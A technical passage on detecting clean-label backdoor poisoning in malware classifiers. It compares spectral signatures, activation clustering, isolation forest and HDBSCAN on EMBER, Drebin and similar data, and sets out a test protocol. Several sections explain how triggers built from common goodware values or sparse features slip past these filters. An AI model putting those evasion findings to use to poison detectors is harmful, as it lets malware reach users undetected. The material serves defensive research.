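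Chen and colleagues also used the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For one sample, let *a* be its mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its mean distance to the other cluster. Its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*). File P is 2 away from Q and on average 5.26 from the clean files, so its silhouette is 0.62. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for the average silhouette of a class. In their tests, every clean class scored 0.11 or less, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

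That threshold does not transfer to other kinds of data. The toy class averages 0.60 with the poisoned files and 0.51 without them, so a threshold of 0.15 would flag it either way. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a similar overlap on images, where many clean sets scored at least as high as sets that included triggered images. That paper studied weaknesses that arise without poisoning, so its triggered images had not shaped the model as poisoned training data would.

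Chen and colleagues got their best results from exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes a suspect cluster, trains a new model without it and uses that model to classify the removed samples. The defender then divides *l*, the number of removed samples that get their recorded label, by *p*, the number that get the most common other label, and treats the cluster as poisoned if the result is below a threshold, 1 by default. The poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, and the clean ones scored 3.54 or more. But those attacks used false labels. In a clean-label attack the poisoned goodware really is benign, so a model trained without it would probably still classify it as benign, and the test would miss the poisoned cluster.

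*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) measured how well a size rule controls false alarms. The preprint's code flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class. It flagged nothing on clean chest X-rays or in three of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. In the other two CIFAR-10 runs, which differed only in their random seed, it flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of all images. Two of the clean classes that Chen and colleagues tested split 70/30, so this rule would have flagged their smaller clusters too.

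The size rule can also fail in the opposite direction. When Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and gave every poisoned image the same label, they made up half of that class. The code flagged no samples, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. This is less of a problem for malware training sets, because a typical attack poisons only about 2% of the goodware.

### Isolation forest

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poisoned samples as a group, while isolation forest scores samples by how easy they are to separate from the rest. Anomalies are "few and different", as Liu, Ting and Zhou put it in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, so random cuts should isolate them quickly.

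1. Draw a small random subsample of the data. MathWorks, whose software includes the method, uses up to 256 samples per tree.
2. Choose a feature at random, and a random cut value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the subsample.
3. Divide the subsample at the cut and repeat on each part until every sample stands alone. The cuts form a tree.
4. Build many trees. ikpykit's *IForest* builds 100 by default.
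5. For each sample *x*, count the cuts on its path through each tree and take the average, E(*h*(*x*)).

SWI-Prolog's documentation gives the score as *s*(*x*) = 2<sup>−E(*h*(*x*)) ÷ *c*(*ψ*)</sup>, where E(*h*(*x*)) is the sample's average path length and *ψ* is the subsample size. The divisor *c*(*ψ*) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a random binary tree of that size, and equals 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*ψ* − 1)) − 2(*ψ* − 1)/*ψ*. A sample with an average path length of exactly *c*(*ψ*) scores 0.5, and easily isolated samples score closer to 1.

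Suppose the subsample is A, E, G and P, with values 0, 1, 2 and 6 on feature 1, and every cut uses that feature. With probability 4/6, the first cut falls between 2 and 6 and isolates P at once. With probability 1/6, it falls between 1 and 2 and leaves G and P together, so isolating P takes a second cut. With probability 1/6, it falls between 0 and 1, and isolating P then takes 2.2 cuts on average, counting the first. P's overall average is 4/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 2.2 = 1.37 cuts. For four samples, *c* is 2.17.

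| File | Feature 1 | Average number of cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.17 | 0.50 |
| E | 1 | 2.80 | 0.41 |
| G | 2 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| P | 6 | 1.37 | 0.65 |

Poisoned samples that share a trigger can make one another harder to isolate. If the subsample also contained Q, no cut on feature 1 could separate P from Q, and isolating either file would take an extra cut on feature 2. Statisticians call this masking, and Liu, Ting and Zhou use small subsamples partly to reduce it. A subsample of 256 from goodware with 2% poison holds about five poisoned files on average, compared with 6,000 in a full class of 300,000.

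Isolation forest needs no neural network or cluster count, so it is easy to run on malware features. But it spreads its splits over all the features, so with 2,381 features, most splits use features the attacker didn't change.

### Changes for malware data

Severi and colleagues adapted these filters to Windows malware features and searched only the benign-labelled samples. This doubles the poisoned share, which halves the squared distance required by the separation condition, from 600*σ*² to 300*σ*².

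Severi and colleagues also replaced the network's activations, which tree models lack, with the values of the 32 most important features. This leaves fewer irrelevant features for the filters to search, but it assumes, as they state, that the defender knows the attacker will pick influential features.

Their third change was to use HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense groups, in place of k-means. Goodware contains many natural groups, so there is no reason to expect exactly two clusters. HDBSCAN works as follows:

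1. For each sample, measure the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, where *k* is the "minimum samples" setting. If this distance is larger than the distance between two samples, use it instead. This pushes samples in sparse areas further apart.
2. Connect all the samples with the shortest possible set of links.
3. Remove the links one at a time, longest first. When a group breaks in two, a part smaller than the "minimum cluster size" becomes noise instead of a cluster.
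4. Keep the clusters that last over the widest range of link lengths.

Without step 1, the longest link in the toy run has length 4 and joins the clean files to the poisoned pair, P and Q. Removing it separates the pair, which forms a cluster if the minimum cluster size is 2 but becomes noise if it is 3. In both cases HDBSCAN then splits the clean files into two clusters of four, because those groups are dense too.

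Severi and colleagues calculated a silhouette score for each cluster and removed samples from it with a probability that depended on the score, rather than deleting the smallest cluster. The intuition is that files with the same trigger values should form an unusually tight group, but many versions of one popular program could also form a tight group.

### Choosing the settings

The two malware studies attacked with the same poison rate, 1% of the training set, but ran the filters with very different settings.

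| Setting | Severi and colleagues | Utomo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features searched | 32 most important | 32 selected, standardised |
| Share removed by spectral signatures | 15% | 2% |
| HDBSCAN minimum cluster size | 1% of goodware (3,000 files) | 0.5% |
| HDBSCAN minimum samples | 600 files | 0.1% |
| Isolation forest contamination | library default | 2% |

The share of files removed limits both recall and precision. If 2% of the goodware is poisoned and the filter removes 1%, recall cannot exceed 50%. Severi and colleagues removed 15% of 300,000 benign files, or 45,000, to find 6,000 poisoned ones, so precision could not exceed about 13%. Removing 15% matches the rule of removing 1.5 times the expected poison when 10% of the class is poisoned, a poisoning rate that Tran and colleagues used on images. At a 2% poisoning rate, the same rule would remove 3%, or 9,000 files.

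Utomo and colleagues do not state whether their 2% applies to benign rows or to all rows. Their training set had 60,000 benign files, of which 1,200 were poisoned. Removing 2% of the benign files removes exactly 1,200, so it would catch every poisoned file only if it removed no clean ones.

A company does not know the poisoned share, but it can sort the scores and look for a jump, such as the one from 4 to 16 in the toy example. If the cut is too high, the files just below it will have the same unusual feature values as the files just above. If it is too low, the files near the cut will have little in common, and the retrained model may raise more false alarms on rare software. A smooth curve suggests that *v* does not point at any poisoned group, so removing more files may not help. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports tests on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The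 spectral filter picked out 135 images per class, and in most of the tests none of the 135 was poisoned.

Contamination is the share of samples that isolation forest should treat as anomalies, so a wrong value has the same effects. A fixed value flags the same share of files whether or not an attack took place. The default of 10% in ikpykit, for example, would flag 30,000 of 300,000 benign files in a clean set. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also has an "auto" setting, which places the threshold at a score of 0.5 in the formula above. The number of flagged files then depends on the data, so a sudden rise from one month to the next is worth investigating, although new kinds of software could also cause it.

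A minimum cluster size that is too large hides small attacks. With a minimum of 3,000 files, an attack that poisons 0.25% of the training set, or 1,500 files, cannot form its own cluster. HDBSCAN will label those files as noise or absorb them into a bigger cluster. A few huge clusters and a lot of noise are a sign that the minimum is too large. If it is too small, HDBSCAN returns hundreds of small clusters, most of them ordinary software families, and the poisoned one is hard to pick out.

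The minimum samples setting controls how dense an area must be to count as a cluster. Severi and colleagues report using 0.5%, or 600 points, but 0.5% of 300,000 is 1,500, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both values. Utomo and colleagues add a maximum cluster size of 10%, which presumably spares the large clusters of ordinary goodware, and a minimum keep probability of 0.2. If that means every file has at least a 20% chance of being kept, the filter's average recall cannot exceed 80%, however well the clusters match the poison.

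Every filter that removes a fixed share of samples will remove some even when the data is clean. A NIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) objected that the paper did not test whether harmless outliers would fool the method. A defender can test this by running the filter with the same settings on trusted goodware and comparing the scores and cluster sizes with those from the untrusted files. Chen and colleagues recommend the same comparison for setting the silhouette threshold. Repeating the run with several random seeds also helps, since Tamang's false alarms appeared in only two of the five runs.

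## Choosing the features to search, and why malware features weaken image filters

Any of these filters can run on a file's raw features, on a few of them, or on numbers that a trained model computes from them. This choice can matter more than the choice of filter. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, showed this on photographs with an attack that changes only labels. They applied a single test, which checks whether a picture has the same label as the pictures most similar to it, to several representations. The test scored 0.546 for dogs relabelled as cats when it used the activations of a network trained on the poisoned labels, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It scored 0.967 when it used the outputs of DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels.

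A malware team can't use that solution, because DINOv2 accepts only images and clean-label poison is correctly labeled. The team has to build a representation from the features it already extracts, and those features violate most of the assumptions behind the image filters.

### What held for images

The image filters depend on a neural network to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Tran and colleagues found this separation only in the network's activations, not in the pictures themselves. They reasoned that training rewards a network for amplifying a trigger, since the trigger alone predicts the label. This works best when the label is false, because nothing else in a picture of a plane points to "bird". In a clean-label attack, the rest of the picture also points to the label, so training gives less reward for amplifying the trigger. The separation should therefore be weaker for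 clean-label poison, even on images. The clean-label tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* support this. The spectral filter missed the poisoned pictures in most tests, even though the researchers had told it which class to search. They believe this happened because the poisoned pictures lay close to clean ones of the same class.

Tree models have no activations, so a team that uses them would have to train a separate network just for filtering, and the poison might not be clearly visible in that network's activations. The strongest attack by Severi and colleagues on LightGBM used only 8 trigger features, while a 32-feature trigger on EmberNN was slightly less effective.

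Image data sets also have many classes, each with a narrow subject, so a defender can compare one class with the others. Malware detectors usually have only two classes. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that methods that look for a shortcut into one class among several don't carry over to malware detection.

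Goodware is more varied than an image class such as birds, because it includes games, printer drivers and accounting programs. When Severi and colleagues clustered benign-labelled data for their 2024 paper, some runs produced more than 1,000 clusters. In the 2020 experiments, HDBSCAN removed between 93,430 and 137,597 clean files from a benign class of about 300,000 while searching for 6,000 poisoned files.

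Deleting clean images does little harm when the remaining ones look similar, but deleting unusual goodware can cause false alarms. Severi and colleagues (2024) compared removing suspicious clusters from EMBER with keeping them and overwriting their most important features. Removal gave a false positive rate of 2.03% to 2.13%, against about 1.65% for overwriting, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 extra false alarms per million benign files. They trained on a tenth of the data, so the gap might be smaller with a full set. Overwriting also left more of the backdoor in place.

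### How a trigger gets lost in the distance

The problem is easiest to see with Android features. Each is 0 or 1, so the squared distance between two apps is the number of features on which they differ. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,507 Android features, of which an average app has 41. The paper's trigger adds 16 features, which takes the average app to about 57. About a quarter of apps have 57 or more without the trigger.

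Suppose clean apps A and B have 41 features each and share 11. Each has 30 features that the other lacks, so the squared distance between them is 60. The attacker adds the 16 trigger features to B, and A has none of them. B then has 46 features that A lacks, and the squared distance rises to 30 + 46 = 76. The distance, its square root, rises only from 7.7 to 8.7.

A third app, C, is clean but large, with 57 features, 11 of them shared with A. It is also at a squared distance of 76 from A, so a filter that measures distance from A cannot tell the poisoned app from the large one. Two poisoned apps aren't unusually close to each other either. Their trigger features match and add nothing to the distance, so if they were 60 apart before the trigger was added, they are still 60 apart afterward, like any two average clean apps.

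Features that both apps lack add nothing, so half a million more unused features would not change these numbers. The trigger is hard to see because the apps already differ in 60 ordinary ways. A defender can remove most of those differences by comparing the apps on only 32 features. Suppose each app has just one of the ordinary features on that list, and the two apps have different ones.

| Features compared | Two clean apps | A clean and a poisoned app | Two poisoned apps |
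|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,507 | 60 | 76 | 60 |
| 32, including all 16 in the trigger | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 32, including 4 of the trigger's | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 32, including none of the trigger's | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The table gives squared distances. When the feature list includes the whole trigger, the squared distance between a poisoned app and a clean app is nine times that between two clean apps. If the list leaves out the trigger entirely, no filter can detect the poison, whatever its settings.

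Windows features are mostly counts and sizes, so more of them contribute to the distance. After standardisation, the squared distance between two unrelated files averages 2 per feature, or 4,702 over the 2,351 features of the first EMBER format. A trigger that sets 17 features to values three standard deviations from the mean adds about 136 to that average, or less than 3%. Over only 32 features, including all 17, the same trigger raises the average from 64 to 200.

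Most EMBER features come from hashing, so an attacker can't easily target a chosen bin. Severi and colleagues counted 35 features that someone could edit directly, and their tool could safely control 17 of them. The other 2,300 or so features therefore add noise to the comparison but contain little of a practical trigger.

### All features against the 32 most important

Severi and colleagues measured this effect with isolation forest. When they ran it on all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned samples on EMBER, none on Drebin and 12.5% on Contagio. The trigger's share of the features differed widely between these data sets.

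| Data set | Features per file | Features in the trigger | Trigger's share of the features | Poison found using all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio (PDFs) | 135 | 30 | 22% | 12.5% |
| EMBER (Windows) | 2,351 | 17 | 0.7% | about 1% |
| Drebin (Android) | over 545,000 | 30 | 0.006% | 0% |

The share of poisoned samples found falls as the trigger's share falls. Three data sets are too few to establish a rule, and the attacks also differed. The PDF and Android triggers copied combinations of values already common in goodware, which makes them harder to find.

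On the 32 most important EMBER features, the same algorithm removed all 6,000 poisoned files in two of the three types of attack, along with 11,184 to 15,362 clean files. Much of the improvement comes from the random cuts being more likely to use a trigger feature. If each feature is equally likely to be chosen, a path of eight cuts through all 2,351 features has about a 6% chance of using at least one of the 17 trigger features. With only the 32 selected features, that chance rises to about 95% if ten of them belong to the trigger.

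Isolation forest found only about 3% of the poison from the third type of attack, which used common combinations of values. Searching a short list of features makes an unusual trigger easier to detect, but it doesn't make a trigger built from common combinations stand out.

### The bet on important features

A defender who searches only the top features assumes that the attacker used them. This is reasonable because the attacker needs to change the model's answer, and the features the model relies on most have the most influence over it. Severi and colleagues (2024) shortened the list further, to 16 features for Windows files and 4 for network traffic. They fitted a decision tree to part of the data and ranked each feature by how much its splits reduced entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are in a group. This method can rank features for any type of model, including one that has no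 built-in importance scores.

Searching for rare values fails when the trigger's values are common. A trigger built from individually chosen rare values matches no clean files once it has three or four features. Severi and colleagues instead built triggers from combinations found in real goodware, and even with up to 32 features these still matched hundreds or thousands of clean files. When Utomo and colleagues changed only the values of a fixed set of trigger features, isolation forest's recall ranged from 100% to almost zero.

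The search also fails when the trigger's features are not on the list. Severi and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features in the trigger so that the poisoned files no longer cluster together. They expect this to weaken the backdoor, and cite earlier work on network traffic in which triggers that avoided relevant features usually failed.

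A defender could instead search the features an attacker can edit. For EMBER, those would be the 35 directly editable features, whether or not the model relies on them. None of the studies in this section tested a filter on that list. An attacker who writes new software instead of modifying existing programs would control more features. Tian and colleagues consider every Drebin feature editable, so this approach would not narrow the search on Android.

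### Sparse features as a weakness of the detector

Tian and colleagues dispute this assumption. They argue that malware features leave large parts of the feature space almost empty, and that a model can learn a trigger there from very little poisoned data. On Android, the empty regions come from features that very few apps have. On Windows, they come from features that have a huge range but fall within a small part of it for nearly all files. For example, a program can have up to about 100 writable sections, but most have only a few.

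A few poisoned files can't change the model much in a crowded region, because it must still classify the many clean files there correctly. In an empty region, the model can learn to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is benign without making any new mistakes. Tian and colleagues also poisoned goodware that was unlike most other goodware, which forced the model to use the trigger to classify it.

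Poisoning 30 of the 300,000 benign EMBER files, or 0.01%, left a neural network detecting only 0.018% of triggered malware. On Android, 100 poisoned apps reduced detection to 0.045%. Even after poisoning, the Android trigger features were not among the 100 features that most strongly indicated goodware, so a filter that ranks features this way could miss them.

These results seem to conflict with the view that a trigger must use important features, but the type of model may explain the difference. Tian and colleagues' strongest results came from neural networks, and the attack was relatively ineffective when they transferred it to LightGBM. A tree model uses only the features it splits on, and 30 files are unlikely to make it split on a new one, whereas a neural network gives every feature some weight. Searching only the important features is therefore probably safer for a team that trains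 tree models, although Tian and colleagues did not test a filter on the top 32 features of either model.

They did test isolation forest and activation clustering with default settings, the second on the activations of the backdoored network.

| Data set | Poisoned files | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 30 | Isolation forest | 0 | 6,839 |
| EMBER | 30 | Activation clustering | 2 | 39,343 |
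| Android | 100 | Isolation forest | 0 | 500 |
| Android | 100 | Activation clustering | 0 | 6 |

So few poisoned samples would also defeat many image filters. When 0.01% of the samples are poisoned, Tran and colleagues' separation condition requires the clean and poisoned means to be about 245*σ* apart. Tian and colleagues suspect that most of the defences failed because researchers had designed them for images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, or for attacks that use false labels.

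Their remedy is to close the empty regions before training:

1. For each Windows feature, find the values below which 25% and 75% of files lie. Replace any value more than three times the gap between them beyond either one with the nearest limit.
2. Where a feature still has a very large number of values, divide its range into 100 equal segments.
3. Merge each segment that holds less than 8% of the files into a neighbouring segment, choosing the neighbour with the more similar mix of malware and goodware.
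4. For Android, where a feature can only be 0 or 1, drop the features that fewer than 1% of training apps have.

With the compressed model, a small number of poisoned files no longer produced a working backdoor on EMBER. The model's accuracy on clean files was 99.175%, but its false positive rate was 0.738%, compared with 0.482% for the original network, or about 2,600 more false alarms per million benign files. The Android version reduced 1,507 features to 968 and improved robustness only modestly.

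Compression did little to help isolation forest or activation clustering. With 2,000 poisoned files in the compressed EMBER set, isolation forest removed 1,862 of them, but it also removed 206,043 clean files, and accuracy on clean files fell from 99.2% to 88.1%. Deleting the same share of the benign files at random would have caught about 1,370 poisoned files. Activation clustering removed six poisoned files and 14,878 clean ones. On the compressed Android set, it caught 63 of 300 poisoned apps and discarded 56,055 of about 120,000 benign apps, which is worse than random deletion. Compression is more useful for making the detector harder to poison than for preparing data for filtering.

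### Comparing the representations

A defender of a malware detector has four main candidates.

| Representation | Tests on malware features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All raw features | Severi and colleagues (2020), Tian and colleagues | Isolation forest found between 0% and 12.5% of the poison |
| Most important features | Severi and colleagues (2020 and 2024), Utomo and colleagues | Filters found all the poison in some attacks and almost none in others |
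| Network activations | Tian and colleagues | Activation clustering found 2 of 30 and 0 of 100 poisoned files, and 6 of 2,000 after compression |
| Tree-leaf patterns | None in the studies discussed here | Unknown |

Raw features have the weakest record, including outside malware. *CatBack* (2025), which studies backdoors in tabular data, reports that isolation forest flagged exactly as many rows as were poisoned in two tables, 520 in one and 9,296 in the other, but every flagged row was clean. DBSCAN, an older density-based clustering method, caught 94 of the 520 poisoned rows in the first table but also flagged more than half of the clean rows.

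The evidence on network activations is mixed. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) applied spectral signatures to 64 activations near the output of TabNet, a neural network for tables, and found a clear separation between poisoned and clean rows, though the data were not malware features. Scarce poison may explain the poor results in Tian and colleagues' first tests, which used far less of it than most studies. It is a weaker explanation for their compressed EMBER test, where activation clustering missed nearly all of the 2,000 poisoned files, which made up about 0.7% of the benign class. That test used one attack and one clustering method, and spectral signatures or HDBSCAN might do better on the same activations.

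Tree-leaf patterns would give LightGBM users a learned representation without a neural network. Each file ends in one leaf of every tree, so a model with 100 trees describes a file by 100 leaf numbers, and two files are similar if they share many leaves. Features that no tree uses drop out, which should reduce the noise that hides a trigger in the raw vector. If the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned files should also share leaves in the trees that split on the trigger. Poisoned files whose trigger copies common goodware might still share those leaves with thousands of clean files. A team could easily test this by planting known poison in a copy of its own training set and comparing the same filter's results on the leaf numbers and on the top 32 features.

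## Testing a filter, and its detection rates against explanation-guided backdoors

A company doesn't know which files in its live feed are poisoned, so it has to plant poison in a copy of the training set and measure the filter's poison recall there. It can write the trigger directly into the feature vectors of some benign files, without modifying any programs. The test should include a trigger made of unusual values and another made of ordinary values, because a filter may catch only the unusual one. It should also cover more than one poison rate.

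### Five versions of the detector

The company trains the same detector five times and changes only the training data.

| Version | Training data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | The copy, with nothing planted | The normal false positive rate, and whether the trigger fools an unpoisoned model |
| Clean and filtered | The same copy after the filter has run | The filter's cost when there is no attack |
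| Poisoned | The copy with planted poison | Whether the planted attack works |
| Poisoned and filtered | The poisoned copy after the filter has run | Recall, precision, and the ASR and false positive rate that remain |
| Randomly thinned | The poisoned copy, minus as many random benign files as the filter removed | The effect of deleting files without any skill |

"Clean" here means only that the company has planted nothing. If the copy already contains an attacker's files and the filter finds them, the test will count those detections as mistakes, so the company should use the data it trusts most.

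The two clean versions can be reused for every attack, and each combination of trigger and poison rate needs three more. Three triggers at two poison rates therefore take 2 + 6 × 3 = 20 training runs, or 100 with five random seeds. Several seeds are needed because poisoning results vary a lot. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), a study of backdoors in detectors that examine network traffic, averages five seeds and reports that attack success rates tended to cluster around two values, so a single run could have landed near either one.

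The number of test files also limits how precisely the company can measure the ASR. That study added the trigger to 200 test files from each of two data sets and to 80 from a smaller one. With 200 files, an ASR near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, and with 80 files by about 11. The uncertainty is larger still for the ASR of a single malware family.

Recall is undefined when the data contains no poison, so a filter run on clean data is measured by the share of files it removes. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) ran spectral signatures on unpoisoned code samples and got an accuracy of 0.90, which means the filter flagged about a tenth of them.

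Good results on one data set may not carry over to another. Tamang planted 471 poisoned chest X-rays, which made up 28% of their class. Across five runs, activation clustering flagged between 466 and 471 of them, with no false positives. The same code flagged none of the poisoned photographs described earlier, which made up half of their class.

Filters that learn from a trusted set should also be tested with one poisoned file planted in that set, to see how much they depend on it being clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) tested defences for image models that assume the trusted examples are clean, and a single poisoned example in the trusted set was enough to make one detector worse than random guessing.

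### Checking whether the trigger works without poison

If a trigger fools even an unpoisoned detector, filtering the training set cannot fix the problem. The company can check for this by testing the unpoisoned detector on malware with the trigger.

Suppose a clean detector catches 1,000 malware files. After the company adds the trigger to them, the clean detector catches 700 and the poisoned detector catches 100 of those 700. The poisoned detector misses 90% of the files, but the poison causes only 600 of the 900 misses. The attack success rate (ASR) is 86%, measured over the 700 files that the clean detector still catches. A perfect filter would raise detection to 70%, and a company that hadn't tested the clean detector on the triggered files might blame the filter for the other 30%.

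The effect can be large. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested triggers made with four different networks on image classifiers. The triggers fooled an unpoisoned classifier between 41% and 76% of the time, and between 82% and 97% of the time when 1% of the training set was poisoned. Poisoning added about 34 percentage points on average, so more than half of the attack's success did not depend on it. Severi and colleagues (2024) found a similar case in network traffic, where one trigger fooled a neural network without any poisoning, and they treated it as outside the scope of their defence.

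A trigger can also make goodware look malicious to a clean model. When Severi and colleagues attacked EmberNN in their earlier paper, a clean copy of the network often mistook almost all of the poisoned goodware for malware. The exception was a trigger copied from combinations of values in real goodware, which changed the clean network's accuracy on benign files by only about 0.3 percentage points. A company should therefore run the clean baseline on the planted goodware too. If the baseline classifies most of it as malicious, the poison is unusually easy to notice and the test will overstate how well the filter works.

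### Comparing the filter with random removal

Any filter that deletes enough files will catch some poison by luck. If the benign class holds *N* files, *K* of them poisoned, and the filter removes *n*, random removal of the same number would catch *n* × *K* ÷ *N* poisoned files on average. The result varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of

√(*E* × (1 − *K*/*N*) × (1 − *n*/*N*)),

where *E* is that average. With 300,000 benign files, 6,000 of them poisoned, removing 45,000 at random would catch 900 on average, with a standard deviation of 27. About 95% of random draws would catch between 846 and 954. A filter that removes 45,000 files and catches 930 poisoned ones has shown no skill, even though its recall of 15.5% is well above zero.

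The company should also train a detector on the randomly thinned set, because the count alone doesn't determine how a detector will perform after retraining. Deleting benign files leaves more malware than goodware in the training set, which can make a detector more likely to label any file malicious. It then catches more triggered malware for reasons unrelated to finding poison, and its false positive rate probably rises too.

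### Three filters on the first EMBER data set

The most detailed public results for malware come from Severi and colleagues, who poisoned 6,000 of the 600,000 EMBER training files and trained both LightGBM and EmberNN. All triggers used the 17 features that their tool could change, and they ran the filters with the settings given earlier.

The three triggers differ in how visible they are:

- A rare-value trigger uses values that few files have.
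- A mismatched trigger uses values that are more common one at a time but don't occur together in real files.
- A blended trigger uses a combination that many real benign files already share.

Severi and colleagues report how many poisoned and benign files each filter removed. The recall and precision below are calculated from those counts. Removing files at random would give a precision of 2%.

| Trigger | Filter | Recall, LightGBM | Precision, LightGBM | Recall, EmberNN | Precision, EmberNN |
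|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-value | Isolation forest | 100% | 34.9% | 100% | 29.3% |
| Rare-value | HDBSCAN | 63.8% | 3.6% | 51.3% | 2.2% |
| Rare-value | Spectral signatures | 16.0% | 2.1% | 15.1% | 2.0% |
| Mismatched | Isolation forest | 100% | 34.3% | 100% | 28.1% |
| Mismatched | HDBSCAN | 56.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% | 2.0% |
| Mismatched | Spectral signatures | 16.0% | 2.1% | 15.1% | 2.0% |
| Blended | Isolation forest | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
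| Blended | HDBSCAN | 26.8% | 1.4% | 26.8% | 1.3% |
| Blended | Spectral signatures | 5.5% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 2.0% |

Isolation forest was by far the best filter against the rare-value and mismatched triggers, with a precision 14 to 17 times that of random removal. Against the blended trigger, it did about as well as chance with LightGBM and worse than chance with EmberNN. It removed about 9,000 benign files in the LightGBM experiment and 13,000 in the EmberNN one. A company using this filter would probably lose a similar number of benign files in a month without an attack.

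HDBSCAN's recall is respectable in some rows only because it removed so many files. In the LightGBM experiment with the rare-value trigger, it removed about 106,000 files, more than a third of the benign class, and caught 3,825 poisoned ones. Removing that many at random would have caught about 2,120. With the blended trigger, it removed about 117,000 files and caught 1,607 poisoned ones, fewer than the roughly 2,340 that random removal would have caught.

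Spectral signatures removed 15% of the benign files and caught about 15% or 16% of the poison in five of the six experiments, so it did about as well as random removal. Its best result was 962 poisoned files, where random removal would have caught about 900. Its worst was 328, for the blended trigger for LightGBM. That is far too few to be explained by chance, and it means the filter removed poisoned files less often than benign ones. This is probably because writing common values into a file makes it more typical than the average benign file, so a filter that looks for unusual files tends to keep it.

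The precision figures are a little uncertain because the counts of benign files removed may include poisoned files. The count for spectral signatures is almost exactly 15% of 300,000, which suggests that it does. If all the counts include poisoned files, isolation forest's precision against the rare-value and mismatched triggers was between 39% and 54%, but the comparison between filters would not change.

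### Detection after retraining

Severi and colleagues also retrained each detector on the filtered data and tested it on malware with the trigger. The table gives the share of triggered malware that LightGBM detected.

| Trigger | No filter | Isolation forest | HDBSCAN | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-value | 59.4% | 99.2% | 74.2% | 71.2% |
| Mismatched | 55.8% | 99.2% | 70.6% | 66.8% |
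| Blended | 83.2% | 83.7% | 84.3% | 79.3% |

Isolation forest restored detection almost completely for the rare-value and mismatched triggers. The filter removed all 6,000 poisoned files, so the retrained detector was in effect clean, and it caught 99.2% of the triggered malware. These two triggers therefore had almost no effect without poisoning. The same can't be concluded for the blended trigger, because its poisoned files stayed in the training set. Its values point strongly towards goodware, so part of the 17% that evaded detection might have evaded a clean model too.

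The gains from spectral signatures are harder to explain. The filter removed benign and poisoned files in nearly equal proportion, which left the share of poison in the benign class at about 2%, yet detection of malware with the rare-value trigger rose by 12 points. The rise may reflect variation between training runs, or the loss of 45,000 benign files may have tilted the detector towards malicious verdicts. Distinguishing these explanations would require results from a training set with files removed at random and the false positive rates of the filtered models, but Severi and colleagues report neither.

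Results for EmberNN were even less predictable. HDBSCAN removed 51% of the poison carrying the rare-value trigger, but detection of triggered malware fell from 41.0% to 35.1%. With the blended trigger, spectral signatures removed no more of the poison than random removal would have, but detection rose from 84.6% to 96.9%.

Another experiment in the paper may help explain the fall. Severi and colleagues let the attacker change any feature and varied the number of poisoned files. With a rare-value trigger of 16 features, EmberNN detected 18.9% of triggered malware at 3,000 poisoned files, 33.5% at 6,000 and 50.6% at 12,000. The attack weakened as the poison increased, so a filter that removes half the poison might make the backdoor stronger. The pattern nearly disappeared with much larger triggers, and Severi and colleagues do not explain it.

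In that experiment, more poison produced a stronger backdoor in LightGBM, as expected. The same results show that a filter with good recall may achieve little. A filter with 75% recall would leave 1,500 of the 6,000 poisoned files in the training set. The table compares results with 1,500 and 6,000 poisoned files for the mismatched trigger at three sizes, averaged over five runs.

| Features in the trigger | Triggered malware detected with 6,000 poisoned files | With 1,500 poisoned files |
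|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 65.9% |
| 8 | 2.8% | 30.9% |
| 16 | 0.02% | 2.5% |

Against the largest trigger, a filter with 75% recall leaves a detector that still misses more than 97% of the triggered malware.

### The same filters on newer data

Utomo and colleagues tested the same three filters on EMBER 2018 and on the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024. They kept the trigger's features fixed (17 for EMBER 2018 and 19 for EMBER2024) and compared eight ways of setting their values. They also compared poisoning random goodware with poisoning goodware that resembles malware. All results are for LightGBM with a 1% poison rate, averaged over three runs.

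Isolation forest's recall was at least 79% in every experiment for four of the eight variants, whose values were rare or unusual in combination. For the other four, whose values were ordinary, recall was never above 29%. The ASR figures are for models trained without any filter.

| Data set | Goodware poisoned | Recall, unusual values | ASR, unusual values | Recall, ordinary values | ASR, ordinary values |
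|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2018 | Random | 89–100% | 61–78% | 0–26% | 6–47% |
| EMBER 2018 | Similar to malware | 90–100% | 89–99% | 0–6% | 43–94% |
| EMBER2024 | Random | 84–100% | 15–17% | 0–23% | 3–11% |
| EMBER2024 | Similar to malware | 79–100% | 93–99% | 0–29% | 67–99% |

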